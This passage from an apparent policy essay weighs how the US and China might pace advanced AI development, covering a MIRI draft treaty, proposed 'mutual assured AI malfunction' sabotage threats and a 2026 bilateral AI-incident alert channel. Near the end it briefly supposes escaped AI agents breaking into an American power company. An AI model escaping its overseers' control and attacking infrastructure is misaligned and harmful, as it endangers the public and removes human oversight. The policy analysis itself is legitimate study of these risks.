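In every case, the real gap stays the same or grows, while the gap customers can see stays the same or shrinks. A delay could therefore make the United States look as if it were losing when it wasn't, and that appearance alone might lead politicians to abandon the rule.

There is some evidence that followers can match a leading model without access to it. Z.ai claimed that its open GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept restricted. But Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cautions that nobody had independently verified the results and that the test was only one measure of hacking ability. Z.ai might also have learned from other American models. If the claim is even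 roughly right, holding a model back for safety gives defenders a few months to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether speed is the main danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here roughly means AI that can reason and plan as well as people in most fields. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. A country that doesn't know what its rival can do tends to assume the worst and may prefer to strike early. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962.

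Kreps thinks faster development would shorten this period, after which AGI could make crises less likely, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and assumes that governments can observe one another's progress through test results and computing use. She accepts that a country may lose out if it is open and its rival is not.

Kreps's argument supports openness better than speed, because governments that could see each other's progress would be less uncertain during a slow approach too. If hurrying at least doubles the risk in each year, halving the dangerous period doesn't help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that racing raises the danger because companies already cut corners on safety to get ahead. He also expected AI to be able to do nearly any computer-based work by the end of 2027.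 That would leave little of the long period of uncertainty Kreps describes, so hurrying could not shorten it much.

### A treaty with inspections

A country can slow down without giving up its lead if its rival slows down too. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach the training limit.

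The draft would also prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build, since better algorithms would undermine the limit. Inspectors would look for cheating by tracking chips and checking how they were used, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find secret work. Chips are relatively easy to count, but research is much harder to police because a few people with a whiteboard can make an important discovery. Each discovery lowers the number of hidden chips needed to cheat.

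The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, think the deeper problem is that military and civilian AI often look identical. An inspector can tell a missile silo from a power station, but to learn whether a model is for logistics or for war, she might have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a group to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it different hardware or watermarks. This would make some inspections less intrusive, but it wouldn't limit how capable any model became, so it couldn't replace MIRI's draft.

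Chatham House, a British think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for the United States and China at present. The US has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself, and China can't accept outsiders examining its models' weights and training. International bodies lack enforcement powers and technical staff. Governments also disagree about what AI can do, which makes it hard to agree on whether someone has broken a rule.

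The claim about American incentives is too strong, though most of this describes the politics accurately. The United States can regulate its own companies, but it can't use domestic law to stop a Chinese laboratory from causing a disaster that reaches America. Only an agreement could provide limits on that laboratory. Chatham House also allows that a crisis could make inaction worse than cooperation. The attack on Hugging Face was a small crisis of this kind, and it was followed by talks but no limits.

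### Threatening sabotage

If countries won't agree to inspections, they might restrain each other by threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a country trying to gain a decisive lead in AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Knowing this should deter each side from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

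The threat works only if each country can see what the other is building, can damage it, and has made clear what would trigger an attack. Relying on spies instead of inspectors means China doesn't have to invite outsiders into its laboratories, but spies may miss a project or misjudge it, and a mistake could start a war. Recursive self-improvement makes projects harder to judge because it has no obvious starting point. If a company uses AI for 30% of its research this year and 60% next year, no single step clearly justifies an attack.

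Sabotage may also achieve less than its advocates hope. By the arithmetic above, destroying half of a country's AI compute would set it back by only about three months, so an attacker who wanted a much longer delay would have to destroy nearly all of it or keep attacking. Secretly corrupting a training run could waste more time, but only until the developer found the fault.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, describes three ways to prevent such attacks. A country can make its facilities harder to damage, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Hiding and hardening data centres protects them but removes the visibility and vulnerability that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which is often unclear after a cyberattack. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about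 AI. A country could therefore attack to prevent an advantage its rival was never going to have.

The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think such attacks are less likely. He argues that even very advanced AI wouldn't let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or stop every missile. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI would still be safe from invasion, so it would have less reason to risk war by bombing its rival's data centres. But the rival's nuclear weapons also make bombing its data centres more dangerous, so the threat to do it is weaker too.

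### A coalition of democracies

Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with one another and deny them to rivals. Anthropic has argued for widening the American lead through tighter export controls and action against distillation. A larger lead would let the leaders spend more time on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a well-informed leader likewise takes fewer risks if the runner-up is far behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in both measures, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

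Regulators and embedded evaluators could look for cheating inside such a coalition, but they would have no access to laboratories outside it. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects that dangers such as an engineered disease wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders, and that countries that had no part in writing the rules would have little reason to follow them. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next large advance in AI. He admits that verification can fail politically. In 2001, after nearly a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

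A coalition could still be a first step towards including China. Noahpinion argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. This is plausible if China expects to lose the race and would rather end it. But a country that is behind may also see an agreement as a way to keep it behind, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan. Much would depend on the coalition's offer. China would gain from a deal that traded chips for inspections, while a simple freeze would preserve an American lead. Export controls could be useful in such a bargain only if the United States were willing to relax them.

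### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's first response to the calls for pacing was hostile. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. We can infer little from Guo's reply about how China would respond to a real offer, because Amodei had proposed an agreement among democracies first and nobody had offered Beijing terms. Trump refused to slow down, saying the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way.

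China has its own worries about AI. On 13 September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI could threaten the country through cyberattacks, leaked data and political rumours spread with fake video, the Associated Press reported. He named Claude and GPT as models that could make software flaws easier to exploit. Much of this concern is about the security of the Communist Party's rule, which an American government would have little reason to help protect. But both countries would benefit from preventing attacks by AI agents that neither controls.

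The two governments began talking within days. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held alongside trade negotiations, as candid and constructive. When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as part of a new dialogue on superintelligence. The dialogue was on the agenda for the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. They were likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

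An alert channel requires much less than a treaty. Both countries need people who will answer at any hour and a shared idea of what counts as serious. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel can't detect unreported incidents, so if a government hid one, the other side would have to discover it independently. It also can't carry warnings about incidents that companies fail to notice.

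Channels like this can also fail when relations are worst. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI might still prevent the mistake that worries Kreps. If escaped Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company, a prompt warning from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

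Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either develops AI. Exchanging test methods could make limits easier later, because countries that measure danger the same way can at least argue about where to set them. China might also restrain its companies without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi would license, restrict or freely allow a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. In June, a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have one by the end of the year.
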